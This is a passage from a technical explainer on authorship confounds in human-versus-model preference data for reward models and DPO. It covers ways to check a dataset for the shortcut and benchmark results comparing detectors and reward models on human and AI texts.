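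| Beam search over random sampling | The model | Predictability | More copying, less variety |
| Document over weakened copy | Most of the content | Traces of the rewriting prompt | A rewrite for every pair |
| Model's best answer over its worst | The model | The judge's biases | Several answers per prompt and a good judge |
| Ties with random labels | Quality | Cues that the ties don't vary | Finding equally good answers |
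| Balanced mix of authors | Nothing, but neither author wins more often | The judge's biases | Discarded or down-weighted pairs |

When people write the chosen answers and the model writes the rejected ones, expert edits and balancing come closest to preserving the human author's contribution while limiting the confound. Edits suit faults that a writer can fix within a passage. Balancing can cover larger differences, such as plot, but it needs a trustworthy judge and enough pairs in which the model wrote the better answer.

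### Checking an existing dataset

The easiest way for a developer to check how much an existing dataset rewards authorship is to train a classifier to tell which answer in each pair is human-written, then combine its accuracy with how often the human answer is chosen. If the classifier is right on 97% of pairs and the human answer is chosen in 80% of them, authorship alone can predict 0.97 × 0.80 + 0.03 × 0.20, or 78% of the labels. With balanced labels the figure is 50% however accurate the classifier is, so high accuracy is a warning only when the labels favor one source.

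A developer can run this check before training, but it shows only that a shortcut exists. To see whether a trained model uses the shortcut, the developer can test it on same-source pairs that people have ranked. After DPO, the test is whether the higher-ranked answer in each pair has the higher implicit reward. A model that has learned only authorship will be right about half the time, as the Pangram detector was.

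The benchmark in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* shows how informative this is. Most of its human-human pairs compare a passage by an award-winning author with a student's imitation of it, while its AI-AI pairs come from a public chatbot comparison site. The figures are percentages of pairs ordered correctly.

| System | Human against AI | Human against human | AI against AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 100.0 | 47.3 | 48.4 |
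| ModernBERT, trained on expert edits | 99.8 | 67.3 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained on expert edits with explanations | 100.0 | 43.0 | 52.8 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 90.3 | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 7.5 | 47.7 | 55.4 |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 67.7 | 67.5 | 59.6 |

The trained Llama and ModernBERT score equally well when comparing a human passage with an AI one. When both passages are human, ModernBERT does well but Llama does no better than the detector, even though both were trained on the same edited drafts. Pair design alone therefore doesn't determine what a model learns, and a developer still has to test the result. The low scores on AI answers are harder to interpret because members of the public supplied the labels and every system did poorly on them.

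PARED's results are a similar reason for caution. Its classifier distinguished GPT-5.1's answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with an AUC of 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. But when it picked the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B, its choice beat a random alternative in only 58% of non-tied comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 answers were often too alike for any selection to help much.

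Pairs in which the model wrote the better answer are the most revealing, because preferring quality and preferring human authorship then lead to different choices. Two reward models could both be 80% accurate on the unbalanced set of 1,000 pairs. One might be right 80% of the time whoever wrote the better answer, while the other might be right on all 800 pairs where the human's answer is better and wrong on all 200 where the model's is, as a pure author classifier would be. To measure this difference, Moya and colleagues take accuracy when the cue agrees with quality and subtract accuracy when it doesn't. In a small neural network, tie training reduced the gap from about 70 percentage points to 45.

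Many datasets can't support this check because they contain no such pairs. Pangram's perfect score in the table implies that the human text was always the better one in that benchmark, so the benchmark can't distinguish a judge of quality from a detector. The human story is also always the chosen one in the part of Xia and colleagues' story benchmark that compares human with machine stories. A developer would have to collect new comparisons, and about 400 would be enough to measure accuracy to within five percentage points.

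Human judges should make at least some of those comparisons without knowing who wrote each text. GPT-4o ordered only 7.5% of the human and AI texts as the experts did, so most of the cases it identified as having a better model answer would have been wrong.
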